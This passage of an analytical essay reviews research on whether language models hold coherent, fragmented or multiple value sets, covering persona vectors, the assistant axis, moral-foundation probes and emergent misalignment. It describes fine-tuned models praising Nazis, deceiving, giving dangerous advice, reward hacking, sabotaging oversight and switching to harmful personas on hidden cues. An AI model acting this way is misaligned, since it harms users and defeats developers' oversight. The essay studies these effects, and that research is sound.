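Some of the orderings are recognisable moral outlooks. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The main ordering in the human data, with a weight of 59%, is similar. Another, with a weight of 26%, favours saving doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal over children and pregnant women. But the human data pool many people's choices, so the figure of 2.57 reflects disagreement between people and doesn't show that any one person holds several orderings.

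Other orderings make little moral sense. Under one of them, Gemma 3 12B protects pregnant women but sacrifices babies in strollers. The formula guarantees that each ordering is transitive, but a transitive ordering need not express a set of values.

The counts are also uncertain. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, and the method was less accurate at recovering five known orderings from simulated data than at recovering fewer. Gemma 4's 1.00 means only that the fit put all its weight on one ordering. That ordering does not necessarily explain the choices, since Gemma 4's shortfall on the moral dilemmas still exceeded the simulated shortfall by 3.3 points.

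A more basic problem is that win rates don't determine the number of orderings. A model that follows one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half will choose each item in a pair 50% of the time, and so will a model that always chooses at random. Which explanation the fit produces therefore depends on its assumptions, including the assumed rate of random choices.

Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't rule out correlated noise. Suppose a model has a single set of values, but the weight it gives to age varies from one reply to the next. All the children's scores would then rise and fall together. The mixture might represent this variation as several orderings, although one set of values with varying weights would describe it just as well.

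### When questions of fact give the same result

The factual tasks make it harder to interpret the extra orderings as values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models produced an effective number above 2. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st of the 50 cities in its most common ordering and third in two others, which had weights of 29% and 12%.

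Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", because the errors concentrate on particular items. Among the triplets that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triplets. They interpret the orderings in the moral task, however, as competing systems of value. In their view, a model is a "parliament of thoughts" that has absorbed the outlooks of millions of authors, and later those of the people who rated its answers.

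However, the same statistical method was used on both kinds of task, and mainly the subject of the questions separates values from confusion here. A model could be confused about where athletes belong in a moral ranking, just as it is confused about Denver. Plural values should also produce more orderings on questions of value. The seven models averaged 2.8 orderings on the moral dilemmas, 2.4 on half-lives, 2.3 on cities and 2.0 on jokes. The moral dilemmas had the most, but jokes had the fewest, even though they are surely more a matter of taste than half-lives are.

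If a model has two moral outlooks, they should rank whole classes of people differently, such as children and professionals, and the same difference should appear in a new task, such as deciding who gets a donated kidney. If the model is merely confused, a few items should change places, with no such effect on the new task. By this standard, the status-based ordering in the human data looks like a moral outlook, but DeepSeek's changing view of Denver does not.

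Even if a model has several real outlooks, knowing them would help little in predicting its behavior if it switched between them at random. Prediction also requires knowing what determines which outlook the model uses. One possibility is the character it is playing.

### Characters as a source of separate values

A persona is a character with its own traits and values that a model can express in its output. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that chatbots are best understood as playing such characters. A model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, so it can also write as a helpful assistant when its opening instructions describe one.

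Shanahan and colleagues compare a model's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that keeps no hidden notes only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. They think that many characters likewise fit the conversation so far, and that each exchange rules some of them out.

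If this picture is right, values should be steadier within a conversation than between conversations. Chawla and colleagues' formula picks a new ordering for each comparison, but they sent each comparison as a separate request, so their results also fit a model that keeps one ordering throughout a conversation. An obvious next step would be to ask many questions in one conversation, although earlier answers could influence later ones.

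Shanahan and colleagues denied that base models have any "true authentic voice". Later training makes a difference. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* contrasts the shifting voices and goals of base models with the steadier character of modern assistants. It remains an open question how much of that variety is left after developers train a model to be one particular assistant.

Persona vectors gave researchers a way to look for characters inside the network. A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method. Starting from a description of a trait, such as flattery, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

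v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

Adding v strengthens the effect and subtracting it weakens it, as in Sauter and Schirmer's experiment. Researchers can also track how far the activity moves along v during a conversation. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Instructions, examples and further training could all shift a model along these vectors. The "evil" vector could be broken down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. So a trait can have a single direction and still consist of parts, much as diSessa's p-prims might combine to resemble an impetus theory.

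### The assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They told three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm, and collected 1,200 responses for each. They averaged the internal activity over the responses that fitted the role, then looked for the main ways the averages differed between roles.

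Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The largest dimension was almost the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. When Lu and colleagues told the models to behave normally, or gave them no role, the models' activity fell very close to the consultants' end. The researchers therefore defined an "assistant axis", which runs from the average of all the roles to the model's normal behaviour.

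Moving a model's activity along this axis changed how it described itself. Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as a language model, even when told to be a debugger. Moving its activity away from the assistant end made it introduce itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. In base models, which had no assistant training, moving activity towards the assistant end produced more text about therapists and consultants and less about religious purpose. Assistant training seems to have built on helpful human characters that the model could already imitate.

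Movement along the axis also affects how often models give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues told models to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests alone. Preventing the models' activity from drifting too far from the assistant end of the axis removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

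Models also drifted without being told to play a role. The researchers had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the three models near the assistant end, but emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

In these conversations, the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, and the researchers concluded that it mattered more than the model's previous position. This looks more like a reaction to the current message than a lasting change of character, because a new character should have tended to persist. The two are hard to separate, though, since each message depends on the conversation before it.

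A model that can play several characters may not have several sets of values. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, yet a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers afterwards. Distance from the assistant is therefore a poor guide to which values have replaced the assistant's. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether, within each role, the model's preferences were transitive or its verdicts on related cases matched. The roles could be coherent value sets or just different styles of writing with a few associated attitudes.

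### One character or many

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combine these findings into what they call the persona selection model. In this model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They present this as an old idea that they are naming and defending, and most of their evidence comes from other people's experiments. One argument for it is that characters can explain why training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour broadly.

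If one model holds several sets of values, the Assistant might be fairly coherent even if the network as a whole is not. A novelist can write a consistent heroine and a consistent villain in the same book. A reader testing the heroine's values would look only at her own lines and actions, because including the villain's would make her seem fragmented.

One of their experiments suggests that a model's characters are less separate than this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model tended to predict the result that led to the task it preferred,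 whereas its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

The Assistant's preferences had affected someone else's line. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. Training may have given the network itself these preferences, or it may have made the Assistant's traits more common in every character. The network may also have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. On any of these explanations, post-training has done more than give one character a set of values.

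*ANIMASK* (2026) found a related effect in fiction. It turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds and had six models play characters with distinct personalities and goals. The stories converged on similar endings, most often a standstill in which characters kept their goals, avoided irreversible steps and waited. If the models had fully adopted their characters' values, different characters should have led to different kinds of ending. The convergence could reflect a shared caution that persists across roles, but it could also reflect a lack of skill at keeping a plot moving.

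Marks and colleagues also discuss contradictions within a single answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. They suggest that the network was trying to portray one character, like an actor given conflicting directions. It may have predicted that the Assistant would both answer "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and be knowledgeable.

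This explanation is possible, but if consistent answers reflect the Assistant's character and inconsistent ones reflect a poor portrayal of it, hardly any answer could count against the theory. An account with many small triggers would explain the reply more simply, as a conflict between a habit of saying "no" to such questions and a correct calculation. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their own account is.

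They describe another possibility, in which a simple mechanism learns which character to use for which request. In their example, a character called Alice knows about events up to 2025, and one called Bob knows about events only up to 2020. If a developer trained a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to answer as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, and Alice would never answer the question, but the user would still be deceived.

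The same thing could happen with values. The imagined model that guards privacy as a legal assistant but not as a marketing assistant might pass every test of coherence in each role, while the company that deployed it got an overall treatment of privacy consistent with neither character's values. To predict this model's behaviour, knowing what triggers the switch between characters would be at least as useful as knowing their values.

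### What the inside of a model can settle

A model's answers alone may never show whether it has several orderings of values, one unsteady ordering or a large set of triggers, since all three can produce the same choices. This is a good reason to look at the network's internal activity. But as with Mazeika's probes, finding a moral concept there doesn't show what the model does with it.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of Haidt's moral foundations in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a similar set in which someone only breaks a social convention. They calculated a direction for each foundation, such as care, by subtracting the average activity on comparison scenarios from the average activity on that foundation's scenarios, much as persona vectors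 are calculated.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions separated relevant posts from others in all seven base models, so this organisation was present before any assistant training. Some separations were slight. The researchers report that a relevant post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Post-training changed the directions, making care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

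Yu and colleagues see this as support for the view that morality has several dimensions and doesn't reduce to harm. But they looked for five directions because Haidt's theory has five categories, and comparing stories about dogs with stories about cats would also produce a direction. The Reddit test shows that the categories correspond to something in the network, but it doesn't show that the network divides morality into five parts.

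The foundations also had smaller parts, which the researchers found using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, care involved separate groups of features for physical suffering and emotional distress. A model might therefore respond strongly to a broken leg and weakly to a called-off engagement, even though both groups contribute to its overall direction for care.

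Yu and colleagues also changed the activity and measured the effect on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers rose or fell almost in proportion to the size of the push along the direction. Pushing only the ten most relevant features usually worked at least as well. The changes also affected answers about political ideology and general values, in ways that match known patterns in people. These effects suggest that the network's moral concepts are connected to one another.

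This still doesn't show that a commitment to care drives the model's behaviour. A model needs to represent loyalty to write a convincing traitor, whether or not it would be loyal itself. The base models had these directions too, and a base model will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a sermon. Pushing on a direction can also change an answer that the model would normally reach through a different mechanism. And the researchers measured answers to questionnaires, which can differ from how a model acts.

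Two unconnected parts of a network can also deal with the same matter. *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, an article in The Decoder, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism when it draws on the knowledge that bananas are yellow and another when it confirms that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it would be a mistake to ask what the book really thinks.

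If values work the same way, a model could use one mechanism to agree that lying is wrong and another to condemn a particular lie. This would explain how a model's principles can differ from its verdicts even when both mechanisms work properly. But the finding is about the colour of bananas and may not apply to values. Separate mechanisms can also agree. Claude presumably gets the colour right by both routes, because its training text supports the same answer each time.

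Batson's comparison may also concede too much, because readers expect some books, such as legal codes and repair manuals, to be consistent. Researchers could test whether a model's values are more like a manual or an anthology. They could suppress whatever internal mechanism the model uses to agree that lying is wrong, then check whether it still condemns lies in unfamiliar stories and whether it starts to lie.

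## What each account predicts for new situations

The dispute over students' ideas of force had consequences for teachers. diSessa and colleagues pointed out that if students hold a coherent theory, a teacher might change it by arguing the merits of a few alternatives. If students have many separate ideas, they need much longer to collect new ones and organise them, and students may differ more from one another.

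Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from helping landlords write misleading letters to tenants. If the model's values are coherent, correcting its view of deception should also make it less likely to help with misleading advertisements and false references. If its values are fragmented, the developer would have to find and correct each kind of case.

Coherence can also make a model's behavior worse, because bad values spread through the same connections as good ones. If someone trained a coherent model on thousands of misleading letters to tenants, it might learn that other people's interests don't matter, and then give careless medical advice. A fragmented model would be more likely to behave badly only when writing to tenants.

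### Predictions for four cases

The table adds the several-sets account, on which a model has more than one internally consistent set of values.

| Case | Coherence | Fragmentation | Several sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task | Morally related behaviour changes, even in other subjects | Behaviour changes in cases that resemble the examples | Many behaviours change together, perhaps only when a cue calls up the new set |
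| Audit on sampled scenarios | Good answers are evidence about most other cases | Good answers are evidence about cases with the same features | Good answers are evidence about the set in use during the audit |
| Unfamiliar domain | The same commitments apply, with mistakes about the facts | Whatever familiar features appear decide each case separately | Behaviour is consistent, but depends on which set the domain calls up |
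| Training on a stated principle | Verdicts change wherever the principle applies | The model recites the principle, but verdicts change mainly near the examples | The principle governs one set and leaves the others alone |

The accounts agree on what an audit can establish about the population of questions it samples. If a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from that population and every answer is acceptable, the rate of bad answers in the population is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce at least one bad answer in more than 95% of such samples. The accounts disagree about questions from outside that population, including those from unfamiliar domains.

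None of these predictions is strict, since defenders of either account can adjust it to fit an awkward result, so it helps to look at what determines how far a change spreads. The coherence account predicts that it will spread to morally related cases even if they look nothing alike, while the fragmentation account predicts that it will spread to cases that look alike even if they have little to do with each other morally.

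### Retraining preferences towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether new preferences carry over to new questions. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question six times, playing citizens with profiles from American census data. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. If a share p of the citizens chose option A, the quantity to minimise was

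loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the smaller model's probabilities for the two letters. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match the votes. If four of the six citizens chose A, for example, the model should learn to choose A two-thirds of the time.

After training on 10,196 questions, the model took 2,550 others as a test. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

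A model that had learned 373 unrelated scores, one for each outcome, could pass this test, so passing it doesn't establish the spread that the coherence account predicts. The researchers divided the questions between training and testing, but not the outcomes in them, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A harder test would leave out whole subjects, for instance by training on poverty and health and testing on prisons.

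The retrained model also seemed less politically biased when the researchers compared its preferences about American policies with those of simulated politicians. That would be better evidence of a general change if none of those policies were among the 373 outcomes.

Another test required free answers to questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The model named its top-ranked option 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model still used its preferences. But if the retraining didn't change its favourite paintings, its free answers could have stayed the same without any connection to the new preferences. The experiment is compatible with all three accounts.

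### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can have stranger effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions, usually by being harmful or deceptive.

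Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. In the original tests, neither made the model broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and what the request implied about the assistant supplying it also mattered.

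A simple version of the fragmentation account has trouble explaining this result, because flawed code and praise for Nazis share no obvious surface features. The connection is that a malicious assistant might produce both. The result favours the coherence account if the training corrupted the model's only set of values, or the several-sets account if it called up another set.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced the effect by training models on bad advice rather than code. The advice covered eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

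*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. If so, the model could become misaligned without learning anything about malice. But Wang and colleagues found a similar amount of misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Erosion therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it might still contribute.

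Wang and colleagues also compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found ten features that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results fit the several-sets account, though a general feature for malice could have the same effects within a single set of values.

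### Why the broad change is easier to learn

All 6,000 training examples were about code, so they neither encouraged nor discouraged a change in the model's behaviour outside programming. To learn the narrow lesson, a model has to learn both the bad behaviour and where it stops, but none of the examples showed a case where the assistant should have behaved well.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence from reinforcement learning that the broad lesson is easy to learn. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a complete example of bad advice, which includes a tone and an apparent motive. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

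Other researchers have tried to find conditions under which a model learns only the narrow lesson. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes 29 schedules for changing the size of the training steps, all for one model and one subject. None produced a model that learned the examples at least as well and was better aligned elsewhere. If training normally adjusted one narrow reaction at a time, we would expect at least some of these schedules to confine the misalignment to the trained subject. But none of the training data showed where the narrow behavior should stop, so we can't infer from these results what happens when the data do.

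### How far the misalignment spreads

The misalignment may be less general than a few shocking answers suggest. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad advice about health, money and extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, all of which allowed an evil answer. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts:

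distance = 1 − cos(question, training average).

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a distance near zero. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to nearer questions. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

Distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well than you would expect from this figure, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest. For the three kinds of advice, nearer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain all of the results, though, because insecure code showed no such pattern.

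Fragmentation predicts the correlation, but the coherence account would also predict it if the network represents two questions as similar because they are morally related. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share a functional structure, which also appears to favour fragmentation.

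Changing the format of the training data is a more direct test. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. On average, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format, although the content was supposed to be the same. A model with a general view about harming people should have learned the same lesson from both. But the two formats may suggest different things about the assistant. A wrong rule in a function about blood donation could be a programmer's mistake, while telling a donor the same thing seems more like bad intent.

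The effect of random tokens is harder to excuse, because a moral commitment shouldn't depend heavily on meaningless text. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight questions from the original study by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. The gap between the least and most harmful versions of a question averaged between 51.5 and 74.1 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The extremes of 200 versions will be far from typical, but each version's score was an average of 30 answers.

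Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets cause the same internal change. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different narrowly harmful datasets changed models' weights in similar ways, and that blends of the resulting models stayed harmful. Li and colleagues' results are hard to explain by a single shared kind of malice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, they found similar internal directions for bad medical and financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure code direction raised them to 15.28%.

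Li and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning doesn't give a model an evil persona. When they told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the −0.08 average includes correlations of −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B. Olmo's correlation was almost the same when it was fine-tuned instead (−0.65). A persona that becomes more likely as a question gets closer to the training data would also fit the fine-tuning results.

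### What an audit would find

The choice of questions can hide much of this variety. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift was

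shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

The shift is the share of the possible increase that occurred. For example, if deception rises from 60% to 77%, it rises 17 of a possible 40 points, so the shift is 0.425.

An auditor who used only the eight questions from the original study would have missed changes in other behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset also produced a rate of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

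These results favour fragmentation, though less strongly than they seem to. Many of the pairs compare different original models, which could have reacted differently to the same training. Responses to the eight questions also predicted the average shift across all behaviours well, with a correlation of 0.84. This suggests the behaviours are at least partly connected, so an auditor could estimate the overall damage from a small sample, but not what form it would take.

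The two newest models changed least, with average shifts of 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Their good values could be firmer, or, in Qwen's case, the training may have had less effect because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, it changed the attention calculations in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma 4 also became much more deceptive, with a shift of 0.425, despite its small average shift.

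### Misalignment that depends on context

Real training data usually contain many good examples as well as a few bad ones. To see what such a mixture does, Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They also trained models on insecure code first and good conversations afterwards, and on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. They asked each model ordinary questions, then similar questions with a cue from the bad examples:

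| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |

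Reducing the share of insecure code to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o, which still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the cue was present.

A narrow cue produced a broad change in behaviour. An instruction to write a Python string involves nothing harmful, and the questions were still about matters such as making money. The several-sets account predicts this combination, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learned "conditional personas". The fragmentation account easily explains why the format mattered, but less easily why it would affect answers on so many subjects.

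However, the switch between sets of values was far from complete. On the fishing trip, more than nine in ten answers were still acceptable. When the researchers added more insecure code, average misalignment rose, but on some questions it fell. If the training were strengthening one malicious character, its influence should have grown on every question. Separate reactions to different questions would explain the exceptions more easily.

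Wang and colleagues used only 200 good examples to suppress the effects of training a model on insecure code, as one might expect if a few connected commitments caused those effects. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the quick repairs in its own experiments were largely due to a difference in the length of the training responses. After the researchers removed this difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

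A repair can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. After 10,000 good conversations, only 0.41% of Dubiński's model's answers to prompts with the coding cue were misaligned. Someone who asked 100 such questions would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Without the cue, the chance would be much lower. The low rate also shows that the good conversations had a large effect on code-like prompts, even though they contained none, which supports some connection.

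*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found a similar gap in more realistic training. Models that learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task properly, became more broadly misaligned. Safety training then improved their answers in chat more than their behaviour as agents, when they used tools and took actions.

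If safety training had corrected a single set of values, both the model's answers and its actions as an agent should have improved. The gap between them favours fragmentation or several sets of values, but it could have other causes. Agents work in many steps, so a model has more chances to go wrong, and a test of actions may measure different faults from a test of answers. Reward hacking also doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none when they trained a model to reward hack on real coding tasks, although the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

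### Teaching reasons as well as examples

In the insecure-code controls, training on the same flawed code had very different effects when the user wanted it for a class, which suggests that a model can learn from the reason for an act as well as from the act itself. This supports Askell and colleagues' concern that a narrow rule about recommending professional help could teach Claude to protect itself first. Developers rely on the same process to train good character, hoping the model will infer a good reason from its examples and apply it elsewhere.

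The legitimate purpose didn't fully prevent misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues put the usual questions in a prompt that resembled the classroom requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Some developers now deliberately give the model a reason for bad behaviour, using a technique called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that makes the behaviour seem acceptable or expected, then remove it after training. MacDiarmid and others found that this substantially reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking. On the coherence account, the technique works because a model that cheats with permission has no reason to conclude that it is dishonest.

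Dubiński and colleagues found signs of a shallower process. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a later question asked for this format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this nearly eliminated the behavior, but only in tests without the instruction.

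With the instruction restored, the model nearly always answered "Hitler". It also gave that answer, less often but still at a substantial rate, when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If the model had understood the original instruction as a reason, it should have treated the opposite instruction as a reason to behave normally. It seems to have reacted to the wording instead, as the fragmentation account predicts. Another inoculation instruction didn't have this problem, so the result may not be typical.

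In a further experiment, the prompt told the model to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to handle "every other input truthfully and helpfully". The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia with this instruction in the prompt, then asked the usual questions, which weren't trivia. With the instruction still in the prompt, about 12% of its answers were misaligned when it had trained on its own false answers, and about 22% when another model had written them. Training on examples that contained only lies partly overrode a principle in the prompt that explicitly limited lying to trivia. Including a chain of thought in the training examples reduced this kind of misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

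All these experiments gave reasons for bad behaviour, and a good principle might generalize further. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same verdicts, with reasons included for only one copy. Both copies should then be tested on cases where the reason and the surface features imply different verdicts, such as the nurse's comforting lie to a dying patient who still has a month to live and a telephone by the bed. If the copy trained with reasons condemned that lie and the other excused it, the reasons would have had an effect that the verdicts alone did not.

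Developers could also train for coherence directly. Ajayi and colleagues suggest basing a reward on their ladders of better and worse outcomes. But flat curves pass their main test, so the reward would also need to require that better outcomes win more often. Even then, a model might learn little beyond how to answer ladders.

### Systematic and erratic failures

A model's behaviour in a new situation may also vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer to a question, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts:

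error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and a model whose answers scatter around the correct answer scores close to 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more erratic, although about as accurate, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions but tended to make more erratic errors on the hardest ones.

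Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. However, their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by the sum of bias² and variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, even though the model has become less biased and less erratic.

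The results are also weaker evidence against coherent values than the word "incoherence" suggests. A model with one firm aim might vary a lot in its answers because it pursues that aim clumsily. A model that chose between two coherent sets of values at the start of each attempt might also vary a lot. Fragmented values, meanwhile, can produce steady answers. Most of the tasks had correct answers, so many of the errors probably came from a lack of skill or knowledge.

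The open-ended safety questions relate more closely to values. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected. But the researchers measured variation by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Two answers that expressed the same view in different words could therefore differ on this measure. Classifying each answer by whether the model accepted disconnection would show how much its view varied.

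When developers reward the wrong thing, however, Hägele and colleagues expect a growing share of a model's errors to be systematic as it improves. The model learns to pursue the reward more accurately, so its remaining errors increasingly come from the difference between the reward and what the developer wanted. Reward hacking is an example, and the Anthropic study suggests that its effects can extend well beyond the task where it was rewarded.
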